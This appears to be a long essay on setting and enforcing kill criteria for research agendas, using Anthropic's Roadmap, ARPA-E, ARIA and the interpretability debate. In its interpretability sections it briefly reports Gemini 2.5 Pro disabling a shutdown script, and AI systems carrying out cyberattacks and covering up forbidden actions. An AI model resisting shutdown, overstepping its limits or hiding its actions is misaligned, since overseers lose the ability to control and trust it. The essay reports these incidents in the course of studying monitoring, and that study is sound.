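A stranger reading the log should be able to tell what changed, why, and whether the change made the goal easier to meet. Here is how Anthropic's postponement of the secure-environment project compares with what a log should record.

| What to record | Anthropic's entry of May 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old and new wording | First phase due September 30 instead of May 15 |
| Reason | The resources were going to a broader effort to harden its security |
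| Effect on difficulty | Easier, by four and a half months |
| Results seen so far | Early discussions had made Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years |
| Who approved the change | Not stated |

This is a good entry, particularly because Anthropic volunteered its doubts about the project. It continued anyway to reach "a more confident and grounded view". By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon. That is less than isolating a whole research operation, but Anthropic might not have got that far if it had treated its early doubts as a reason to stop.

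The weakness is that the change came ten days before the deadline. A team can handle late changes with a rule that if it loosens a criterion during the last quarter of the time allowed, it records the original as missed and enters the new version as a separate criterion. Anthropic had set the May 15 date on April 2, so its postponement would have fallen just inside the last quarter. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have postponed for a good reason, but the original deadline would have counted as missed.

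The log should also record corrections of small errors. The main text of Anthropic's May 2026 version gave September 15 as one of the moonshot deadlines. In July, Anthropic changed it to September 30 and logged the change as the correction of a typing error. Without that entry, someone comparing the two versions would reasonably suspect that the company had quietly given itself two more weeks. Readers can check the explanation against the May 5 entry, which already gave September 30.

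Changes of wording are harder to classify. Anthropic originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it specified that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic logged this as a clarification, and the old wording was vague. But a company may revise its constitution months before it deploys a model trained on the revision, so on one natural reading of the old wording, the change gives Anthropic more time. Teams will often see a change like this as tidying up, so someone outside the team should fill in the row on difficulty.

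### Keeping a criterion private

Publishing a criterion can reveal intellectual property or tell attackers about a company's defences, so Anthropic removes some details from the public Roadmap. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Thousands of people can therefore notice if a redacted goal changes, although they may not be free to say so publicly.

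Publishing criteria can also encourage a team to choose easy targets if it expects critics to count its misses. The lemonade sellers likewise stayed in the business district to avoid losing the game. A small team exploring a strange idea may do better to give its criterion only to its funder.

A team can also seal a criterion and reveal it later. It runs the text through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any document into a short string, and publishes the string with the date. Nobody can work backward from the string to the text, but outsiders could guess likely thresholds and test them, so the team should add some random characters to the text before hashing it. When the team publishes the full text, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. The team also has to give the judge a copy beforehand, because otherwise it could seal five different criteria and reveal only the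 one it passed.

### Are public goals commitments?

Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets people to do work they might otherwise put off. Many of the goals need work from departments that don't report to the same manager, and a public date gives them a shared reason to prioritize it. Anthropic believes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had this effect on earlier security measures and safeguards. It also wants other developers to copy the practice, and policymakers and customers to see where safety work is heading.

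A public goal can motivate a company and let outsiders check its progress. After finishing its report on data retention, Anthropic had promised either to publish a new goal within six weeks or to announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it wouldn't, because it had started a major project on data retention and thought that other internal processes would keep the project moving. They may well do so, but outsiders can't see those processes. Dropping the public goal therefore removed the public's means of checking on the project, even if it didn't reduce the company's motivation.

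Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the Roadmap's goals are public goals rather than commitments. Under the revised policy, published alongside the Roadmap, Anthropic is to make a strong argument that it has controlled various risks, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz accepts aspirational goals alongside firm commitments, but finds no firm commitments in either document. Since the company can change both at any time, readers have to trust it. Earlier versions of the policy were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep a burdensome promise or admit to breaking it.

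This objection is right about enforcement. Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't carry it out, but that rule is difficult to apply because "we decided to do something else" and "we didn't have enough people to do this" can both accurately describe the same event, as with the postponement in May, and nobody outside the company decides which description to use.

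The objection is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the Roadmap, because a public goal can make a miss visible even if there is no penalty for it. Anthropic published the Roadmap's wording in advance, so outsiders can see that chemical weapons dropped out of the red-teaming comparison and that the alignment goal has no replacement. They couldn't have noticed either from a press release about the company's successes.

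Mowshowitz also acknowledges that the obvious remedy, having a government decide whether a company's safety argument is good enough, would give the government a power it could use for other purposes. A team choosing a judge faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because anyone who can stop a research agenda can do so for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. One of the team's first aims was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person.

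In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. The deadline was more than three years away, so nobody had to decide whether the team had met it.

A distant deadline offers no check on an agenda until it arrives. OpenAI's promise of computing power could have provided an earlier test, because the company could have reported the team's share every quarter. A shortfall in the first six months would clearly have been a missed target for OpenAI, not for the researchers. A long-term criterion therefore needs a schedule for resources as well as results. It also needs someone senior to the team who is responsible for it and must publish a decision about the goal if the team breaks up.

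In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might totally fail. These are capability goals, and meeting them wouldn't show that anyone could align the resulting systems. The announcement also included no test for what counts as an intern, so people looking at the same systems could disagree about whether OpenAI met the first goal.

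### How ARPA-E handles missed milestones

Funders can enforce criteria that a team might not enforce on itself. ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA, funds risky research on energy technology and reviews every project each quarter. It also has more explicit instructions to end projects than most research funders. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law obliges its programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

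Each ARPA-E team negotiates technical milestones with a programme director before the work starts. Every quarter, the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important ones and may not recover. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed these records from the agency's first six years for a National Academies assessment. The assessment's chapter on *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reports that 55% of quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red, and shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

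| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. In their last quarter, 22 of those 25 had a red rating, which meant they had missed important milestones. But 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, which would be about 170 of the 440, so the agency stopped only about one in eight of the projects that had ever been rated red.

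This could be good judgement or weak enforcement. Two thirds of red quarters were followed by another, so a rule that ended any project after two consecutive red quarters would probably have stopped many more. The National Academies prefer to leave the decision to the director, because a project can also fall behind when its leader is ill or has a family emergency. Some projects recovered after several red quarters and ran to the end. Nobody knows how many of the 25 would have recovered, or how many of the others should have ended sooner.

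The directors often changed the milestones instead. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least a quarter of the periods measured. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out what the team learned, and may lower the target, move the date or remove the milestone. When a team passes easily, the director may make later milestones harder. Changes in both directions are a healthy sign, because a team that wanted only to avoid failure would never ask for a harder test.

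The agency's records don't show why the milestones changed. The database tracked additions and deletions, but staff sometimes edited a target without recording the edit. If a project went from red to green after such a change, its researchers might have solved the problem or its director might have relaxed the target. Goldstein and Kearney found correlations between milestone changes and ratings but couldn't separate these explanations. A one-line reason for each change would have helped, although they would still have needed a comparison group to measure the effect of the changes.

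In a later paper, *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that staff adjusted budgets and timelines more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results, such as publications, than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This difference is consistent with directors cutting weaker projects, but disruption from the cuts could also explain part of it. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make research funding more productive if the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start.

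ARPA-E accepts that risk. Gerbi (2023), writing from inside the agency in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, expects many projects to miss their milestones because the milestones are extremely challenging. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency still holds quarterly reviews. Alignment funders could also combine hard milestones with frequent reviews, but they should probably not adopt the 6% as a target. Most energy projects have a physical device or material to test, and a funder with weaker feedback may need to stop more or fewer projects to make the same number of mistakes.

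### Safeguarded AI and its cancelled gates

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is an example from AI safety itself. It began with the idea that advanced AI could help build narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the original plan, ARIA gave each of three technical areas a sceptical claim to refute. The first area would build tools to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The second would use machine learning to show that systems with guarantees could compete with ones without them. The third would put such systems into real use to refute the claim that nobody would adopt them.

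The machine-learning area had the most explicit gates. Up to five teams received money for three and a half months to develop full proposals, and one organisation would then win £18 million. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required a quantitative measure for each of four technical objectives, with a baseline from existing tools. Applicants also had to predict how each measure would change over two years, both from their own work and from general progress in AI. Asking for both predictions would be useful for any alignment agenda, because a team can easily take credit for improvements that new models would have brought anyway.

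The prize was never awarded. Applications closed on October 1, 2025, and on November 28 the agency announced that it had stopped the selection. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the winner would have spent two years developing now seemed likely to arrive by default. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, but hadn't considered calling off the process so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and so did the chief executive.

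The person running the programme already had the evidence and had drawn the right conclusion from it, but someone less closely involved was the first to suggest acting on it. This is only one anecdote, told by people who were pleased with the decision. Still, it suggests that an outside judge can help by reminding a team that stopping is possible, a use that the experiments on escalation didn't test.

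ARIA also dropped the gate for applications. In July 2026, it was due to narrow this area to two to four fields, such as power grids or clinical trials, in which teams would build a complete product. Before then, it cancelled the second phase and shifted its attention to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that fast AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing first-phase projects continued to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

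Both decisions came from events outside the programme, not from a team failing a technical test. The machine-learning area never settled whether its sceptical claim was true, because ARIA decided that the answer was no longer worth £18 million. The gates measured only whether the research was going well. A plan should therefore also list the assumptions that make the research worth doing, with a date for checking each one. For Safeguarded AI, a suitable entry would have been "If models can do this work without special training by the end of 2025, we will not fund an organisation to train them."

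ARIA has explained its changes fairly well. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, has taken over from Dalrymple as its director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists what has changed since 2024, including that international agreement on the original approach now looks less likely to come in time. The £18 million has gone to the tools. The revised thesis also renumbers the areas, so that "Technical Area 2", which meant machine learning in 2025, now means applications. An appendix explains this, but someone searching for what happened to Technical Area 2 could easily conclude that it was doing well, so a log should never reuse an old label for a new goal.

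The programme's newer projects have shorter cycles. ARIA is now inviting teams to work in eight-week sprints, building security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate red-teaming partner will attack each system, so the builders don't decide whether their own software has passed.

### Choosing a judge

There is less direct evidence for using independent judges than one might expect. In the experiment with executives and a failing product, bringing in a new person worked slightly better than any other remedy. ARPA-E provides a rough check in real research, because its programme directors usually serve three years and 70% of projects changed director at least once. If directors were reluctant to end projects they had chosen, their successors should have ended more of them, but Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between a change of director and early termination.

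This is weak evidence against independent judges. With only 25 terminations, the analysis would probably have missed a difference as large as 4% versus 8%. A project that ends early also has less time to change director, which would hide some of the effect. All the directors were already outside the research teams, so the analysis compares outsiders who chose the project with outsiders who didn't.

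*A Framework for Go/No-Go Decisions in High-Tech R&D* (Woollaston, 2025), a master's thesis, recommends independent gatekeepers, criteria that everyone agrees on at the start, and formal decision points. In a simulation of 1,000 projects, this approach did better than choosing projects by expected return or by risk. But simulated managers have no careers or friendships to protect, so the result is stronger evidence for formal decision points than for independent gatekeepers. The simulation also suggests that a feasibility phase should cost less than 30% of a project's budget and greatly improve the cost estimates.

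Each possible judge has a different weakness.

| Judge | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The research team | Understands the work best | Loses most if the work stops |
| A research lead from another team | Understands the field and can reassign people | May want the team's budget, or be a friend |
| The funder's programme officer | Controls the money | Often chose the project |
| An outside evaluator | Has no stake in the research | Depends on the organisation for access, and perhaps for fees |

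A rival who would inherit the team's computing power is just as unsuitable a judge as someone who is too lenient, although people worry most about leniency. ARIA's call for proposals required reviewers to withdraw from any decision in which they had a real or apparent conflict of interest. A team can apply the same rule by asking prospective judges what they would gain or lose from each result.

The judge also needs enough access to check the result and permission to publish a verdict. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment had to take part of its conclusion on trust. Anthropic has a policy proposal due on December 15, 2026 about the funding, access and independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies. A smaller organisation could start by agreeing in writing that the judge may publish a one-line verdict even if the evidence has to stay private.

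The team should name the judge, and a substitute in case the judge leaves, before it has any results. If a criterion is ambiguous, the judge should also practise applying it. The team can invent three or four possible outcomes, such as a lead of five points on one kind of lie and a loss on another, and ask the judge to rule on each. If the judge can't decide, the team still has time to improve the wording.

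### Attaching a consequence

ARIA could easily cancel its £18 million award because it hadn't yet given anyone the money. Kill criteria are much easier to enforce when work stops unless someone acts to continue it.

For the lie detector, the funder could pay for six researcher-months and hold back the rest. Funding would stop on June 30 unless the judge confirmed that the detector led the probe by at least five points. The team could ask for an exception, but only in writing, and the log would record the missed target and the reason for continuing.

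Some misses should have consequences short of ending the agenda. For a minor milestone, the team might only have to explain the miss publicly within two weeks. For a more important one, it could stop hiring until the judge has reviewed the work. The team should choose the consequence when it writes the criterion, because after a miss the people who want to continue will argue for the mildest one.

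A judge should be able to grant exceptions, since it is sometimes right to continue a project that missed a kill criterion because its leader was ill in the final month. But the funder should count the exceptions, because if nine out of ten teams that miss a kill criterion get one, the next team has little reason to take its own criterion seriously.

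## Deciding what a missed milestone means

Suppose that on June 30 the lie detector leads the probe by one point instead of the required five. Under the June criterion, the team stops developing the method and both researchers move to probes. But the lab still doesn't know why the detector did badly. The cause could be a few lines of faulty code or a flaw in the whole idea of detecting lies from a model's internals.

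### What a failed test refutes

The team predicted a five-point lead because it believed that models represent lying in a consistent way. The prediction also relied on three assumptions that nobody questioned at the time: that the code worked, that the test set contained real lies with correct labels, and that this particular method could find the representation. If the claim and the three assumptions together imply a five-point lead, and the lead doesn't appear, at least one of the four is false, but the missed milestone alone doesn't show which.

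The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test one hypothesis by itself, only a group of them. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, and added that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the *Duhem-Quine thesis*. A research team can hold on to its agenda in the same way, by blaming a different assumption after each failure.

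Probability can be used to estimate how likely each part is to be at fault, even when logic alone can't identify which one failed. Suppose the second column gives the team's initial confidence in each part, the parts are independent, and the detector gets its lead only if all four are sound. Its chance of success was then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 25%. After a failure, the chance that a part is sound drops from *p* to (*p* − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25).

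| Part | Sound, before the test | Sound, after the failure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 90% | 87% | Run the code on a case with a known answer |
| Measure | 80% | 73% | Have an outsider relabel a sample of the test data |
| Method | 50% | 33% | Try an unrelated method on the same test |
| The agenda's claim | 70% | 60% | Clear the other three first |

The missed milestone counts mostly against the method, because the team trusted it least. Confidence in the agenda's claim drops by only ten points, so a researcher who still believes the claim after one failure isn't necessarily making excuses.

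That protection doesn't last long. If checks show that the code and data were sound, the probability that the claim is true drops to 54%. If a second method also fails, and it too had a 50% chance of succeeding if the claim were true, the probability drops to 37%. A third such failure lowers it to 23%. These figures assume that the methods fail for unrelated reasons, so three versions of one technique should count as little more than one attempt.

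The team should start with the checks that take the least effort. It should run them on the baseline too, because otherwise it will correct only the mistakes that hurt its own method.

### Lakatos's test for a changed plan

After missing a milestone, a team will usually propose a change. Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes helps a reviewer judge that change. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that no undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

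In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, closer to the Sun, to explain why Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. Astronomers looked for this body, called Vulcan, for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

Both proposals protected Newton's theory and were respectable when Le Verrier made them, because each gave astronomers a place to look. In Lakatos's terms, a change to a theory is *theoretically progressive* if it predicts something new and *empirically progressive* if some of what it predicts turns out to be true. The Neptune proposal was both, while the Vulcan proposal was only theoretically progressive. Claiming after 50 years of searching that Vulcan must be too faint to see would have been neither.

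A reviewer can turn this into questions for the lie-detection team.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the new plan predict that the old one didn't? | The detector will work at layer 30 and fail at layer 10 | It should do better with more data |
| Would someone who doubts the agenda expect the same result? | No, they would expect no difference between layers | Yes, nearly any detector improves with more data |
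| When will you know? | In three weeks | When models are more capable |
| What did you blame last time, and did the fix work? | The labels; correcting them raised the score as predicted | The labels, then the layer, then the model |

The last question usually matters most, because a single excuse may be correct. Lakatos thought people could judge a programme only over a series of changes, but he didn't say how many failures are too many, so a funder has to choose a number.

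### Ambitious interpretability without a kill criterion

A missed milestone is hard to interpret in the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, because the people working on it never agreed on a result that would show the aim was out of reach. They hope that someone with a network's "circuit diagram" could predict how it will act in new situations. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time.

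Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* sets a guiding goal of "explaining, debugging, and intentionally designing the most intelligent models." It says that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain. But, as is typical, it doesn't describe a finding that would make the company less optimistic. Without such criteria, each group had to decide for itself what to blame when progress was slower than people hoped.

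Google DeepMind's team first blamed its own measure, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. It also listed obstacles that a better measure wouldn't remove. The reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others compensate, which makes the component's importance hard to measure. Models now act over many steps and use tools, which makes the process researchers have to explain far more complicated. Some researchers train models to be easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for frontier models.

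These reasons suggest that the aim is difficult, but the team also had reasons that would have applied even if progress had been fairly good. It wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon. Current models had also begun to do things worth investigating, and simple methods were often enough to investigate them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. The researchers changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time, so they never had to look at its internals.

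By December 2025 the team thought the strongest argument for the pivot was the promise of its new approach. It said it couldn't rule out that the ambitious aim would succeed with more time and investment.

### Leo Gao's defence

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a detailed understanding matters most when two explanations of a model fit its behaviour equally well, such as that it is honest or that it is pretending to be. He also argued that researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know whether it will still work on a very different model. He thought the field was making progress, because the circuits researchers found were becoming simpler and more faithful to what the network does.

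His main example was his own team's work on sparse transformers, small language models trained with nearly all of their connections fixed at zero. For a simple task, such as closing quoted text in code with the matching quotation mark, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the job. They then disabled everything else to see whether the circuit was sufficient, and disabled the circuit to see whether it was necessary. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

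In the blame table's terms, Gao's team kept the agenda's claim and changed the method. The change was progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it led the team to expect smaller circuits, which they then found. But sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and the team had trouble making them larger while keeping the circuits clear. The result therefore supports the claim that people can understand a network built to be understandable, but it is weaker evidence about the networks that companies use.

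Gao had suggested a measure of progress earlier. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one sparse autoencoder into a language model usually made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao mostly agreed, and proposed also measuring whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when each component is active. Progress would mean improving on one measure without getting worse on the other. This gives researchers a direction but no threshold or deadline.

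Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, so the team and Gao could agree on every measurement of the sparse circuits and still disagree about whether they count as progress. If the circuits became ten times smaller again but helped nobody catch a deceptive model, Gao could call that progress toward the aim, while Google DeepMind's team could call it another improvement on a technical score.

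### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers a third explanation for the slow progress. He argues that the field misread the evidence that led it to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis, but his change of mind carries extra weight because he helped produce some of that evidence.

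Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network without enough neurons for every concept uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

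His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added newer architectural improvements but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had the strangest mixtures. This is the kind of test Lakatos asked for, because the two explanations predicted different results.

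The evidence from language models is less decisive. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what people count as one job.

The explanations depend particularly on *recursive generalization*, the idea that a neuron adds new jobs as offshoots of old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The idea is plausible, but it could be used to justify almost any explanation, since an inventive person can link nearly any two concepts. A sceptic could test this by giving judges a mixture of real neurons and fake ones made by combining the jobs of two neurons at random. If the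 judges called 80% of the fakes "related" too, the 90% figure would mean very little. A sceptic could also check records of the neuron during training to see whether the offshoots appeared in the order that the explanation predicts.

### Testing whether neurons are readable

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, comes closer to stating a kill criterion than anything else in this dispute. It describes three findings that would have shown neurons to be the wrong thing to study: that single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, that they respond strongly to a range of inputs no short description covers, or that they cannot be described precisely enough to predict when they are active.

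The researchers tested all three on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. Most neurons had one role that mattered far more than any other. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing strong activations with values simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron.

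These results are impressive, but the three conditions contain no numbers, and readers saw them only alongside the results. If the simulation had recovered 40% of the damage, the researchers could still have called the descriptions useful. The comparison with random text is also a weak test, since passages about the *Titanic* are easy to tell apart from those about nearly anything else.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon tested parts of the argument by applying the same limit, a 2.9% rise in error, to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The model that Goodfire had tested also needed more than the headline figure suggests, because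 Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

A complete account of a large model would therefore have to explain hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, even if every neuron was readable. AI agents could write the descriptions, but someone would still have to combine them into an explanation of what the model does. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which would be better evidence than an audit by the person who proposed it.

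Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that the earlier measure was at fault. Most researchers had described neurons by the texts that activate them, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

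Other critics think readable neurons wouldn't settle the main problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that reverse-engineering was originally meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may still miss what the neuron does in a rare emergency. Chris Potts of Stanford told reporters that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

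The 90% and 0.01% figures don't contradict each other. A person can know the meaning of 90% of the words in a legal code and still be unable to predict how a court would decide a case. Cammarata's work makes it more likely that researchers blamed the networks for problems caused by their own tools. But he hasn't yet shown that researchers can combine readable neurons to make the predictions that achieving the ambitious aim was supposed to allow.

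### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its move away from full reverse-engineering about six weeks after Cammarata's essay, though its priorities had been shifting over the previous year. Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026 gives several reasons for the move, and only one is about slow progress, though an outsider might read the announcement as a verdict against the aim. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. A related reason is that methods that translate internal activity into text are working better. Anthropic now uses them as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

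The other reasons are new safety needs. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also needs to predict how training will affect behaviour, because alignment training often changes a model only in narrow contexts.

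Given these needs, the team would probably have moved away even from an agenda that was making steady progress. Suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of making this change if full reverse-engineering was failing, and a 60% chance if it was going moderately well. Someone who thought the two equally likely before learning of the change should then raise the chance that it was failing from 50% to 60%. Outsiders can learn more from the decision about what Anthropic urgently needs than about whether the old aim is achievable.

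Some Anthropic researchers were still working on the old aim that summer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program, and identifies a second obstacle that would remain even if researchers found perfect components. Components communicate through a channel too narrow to keep them all separate, so the network can contain strong connections between components that never interact in practice. Someone reading the network would mistake these connections for part of the program. The researchers studied them in a model with a single layer, which suggests that much of the ambitious programme was still ahead.

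### What each side would accept

None of these groups has promised to change its mind at a particular number, but most have described evidence that they would find persuasive.

| Group | Evidence it has said would count |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A method, however complex, that verifiably works on an important proxy task |
| Leo Gao | Explanations that are both necessary and sufficient, with less loss of the model's performance |
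| Tigges and colleagues | Against neurons: no identifiable roles, no short descriptions, or no accurate predictions |
| Lindsey | For the team's current work: an effect on safety, either immediately or within 6 to 18 months |

By June 2028, Lindsey's horizon will let outsiders check which methods from this period changed a decision about training or releasing a model. This will test the new priorities but not the agenda they replaced.

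One experiment could provide evidence on all four rows. An outsider would choose 200 unusual situations that were absent from the data used to describe a model's neurons or circuits. One group would use the descriptions to predict what the model would do in those situations. An equally skilled group would make the same predictions after seeing only the model's behaviour in other situations. If the first group did much better, Google DeepMind would have its practical task and Gao would have evidence that detailed understanding generalises. If the groups tied even on a small model whose parts researchers believed they understood, defenders of the ambitious aim would have to explain why. They could blame the descriptions once, but they should then have to say what better descriptions would predict.

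### MIRI's verdict on its own research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI alignment, faced the same decision without a rival group to argue with. In 2017 it began several new lines of research, which its director, Nate Soares, explained publicly in November 2018. The researchers wanted to find new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of numbers that produces today's neural networks. They also wanted to make parts of an AI system's thinking transparent and to experiment with particular alignment problems.

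Soares described the general aim as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. This reasonably describes early theoretical work, but it is hard to turn into a milestone, because people who feel less confused may simply have become used to their own ideas. The announcement set no deadline for any particular result and named no result whose absence would end the work. MIRI also decided to keep most of its findings private by default, partly because it worried that they could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Donors therefore had to rely on the researchers' own reports.

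In late 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He said that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus, partly because they thought the work was going too slowly to produce anything usable before others built very capable AI.

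Soares couldn't say whether the fault lay in the way MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. This is the Duhem-Quine problem in practice, and MIRI's response was sensible. A team can see that an agenda won't finish in time without knowing why it is failing. If the remaining work would take 15 years and the team thinks it has 10, it should change its plans whichever explanation is right.

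The uncertainty matters more to anyone who might take up the work later. If the problem was execution, a stronger team could try again, but if it was the theory, that team would be wasting its time. Because MIRI had kept the research private, outsiders had little to help them decide, and they couldn't tell whether MIRI had stopped work that could have succeeded.

After the verdict, MIRI's leaders spent much of their time looking for a better plan, while some staff continued its more public mathematical research. In 2021 the organisation offered prizes for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, which researchers could use to train models to show their reasoning. By January 2024 it was prioritising policy and public communication, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI had no kill criterion, yet its leaders gave up a favourite project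 after about three years and admitted it publicly. A criterion might have brought the decision forward a year, to when they were already disappointed. It would have helped more by making them record in 2017 which assumptions each result was supposed to test.

### Choosing what to do after a miss

A kill criterion should already specify what to do when it is met, but a missed milestone often leaves that decision open. A judge who grants an exception to a kill criterion has to replace the specified action with another.

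| Decision | Signs that suit it |
|---|---|
| Stop | Unrelated methods have failed, checks on the code and data found nothing, and nobody has a new prediction |
| Shrink | The claim may be right, but better evidence depends on something the team can't speed up, or the existing tools are useful for other work |
| Change the method | The failure points to the method, and the new one predicts something that the old one didn't |
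| Extend once | The team lost time for a reason unrelated to the idea and can list the work that remains |

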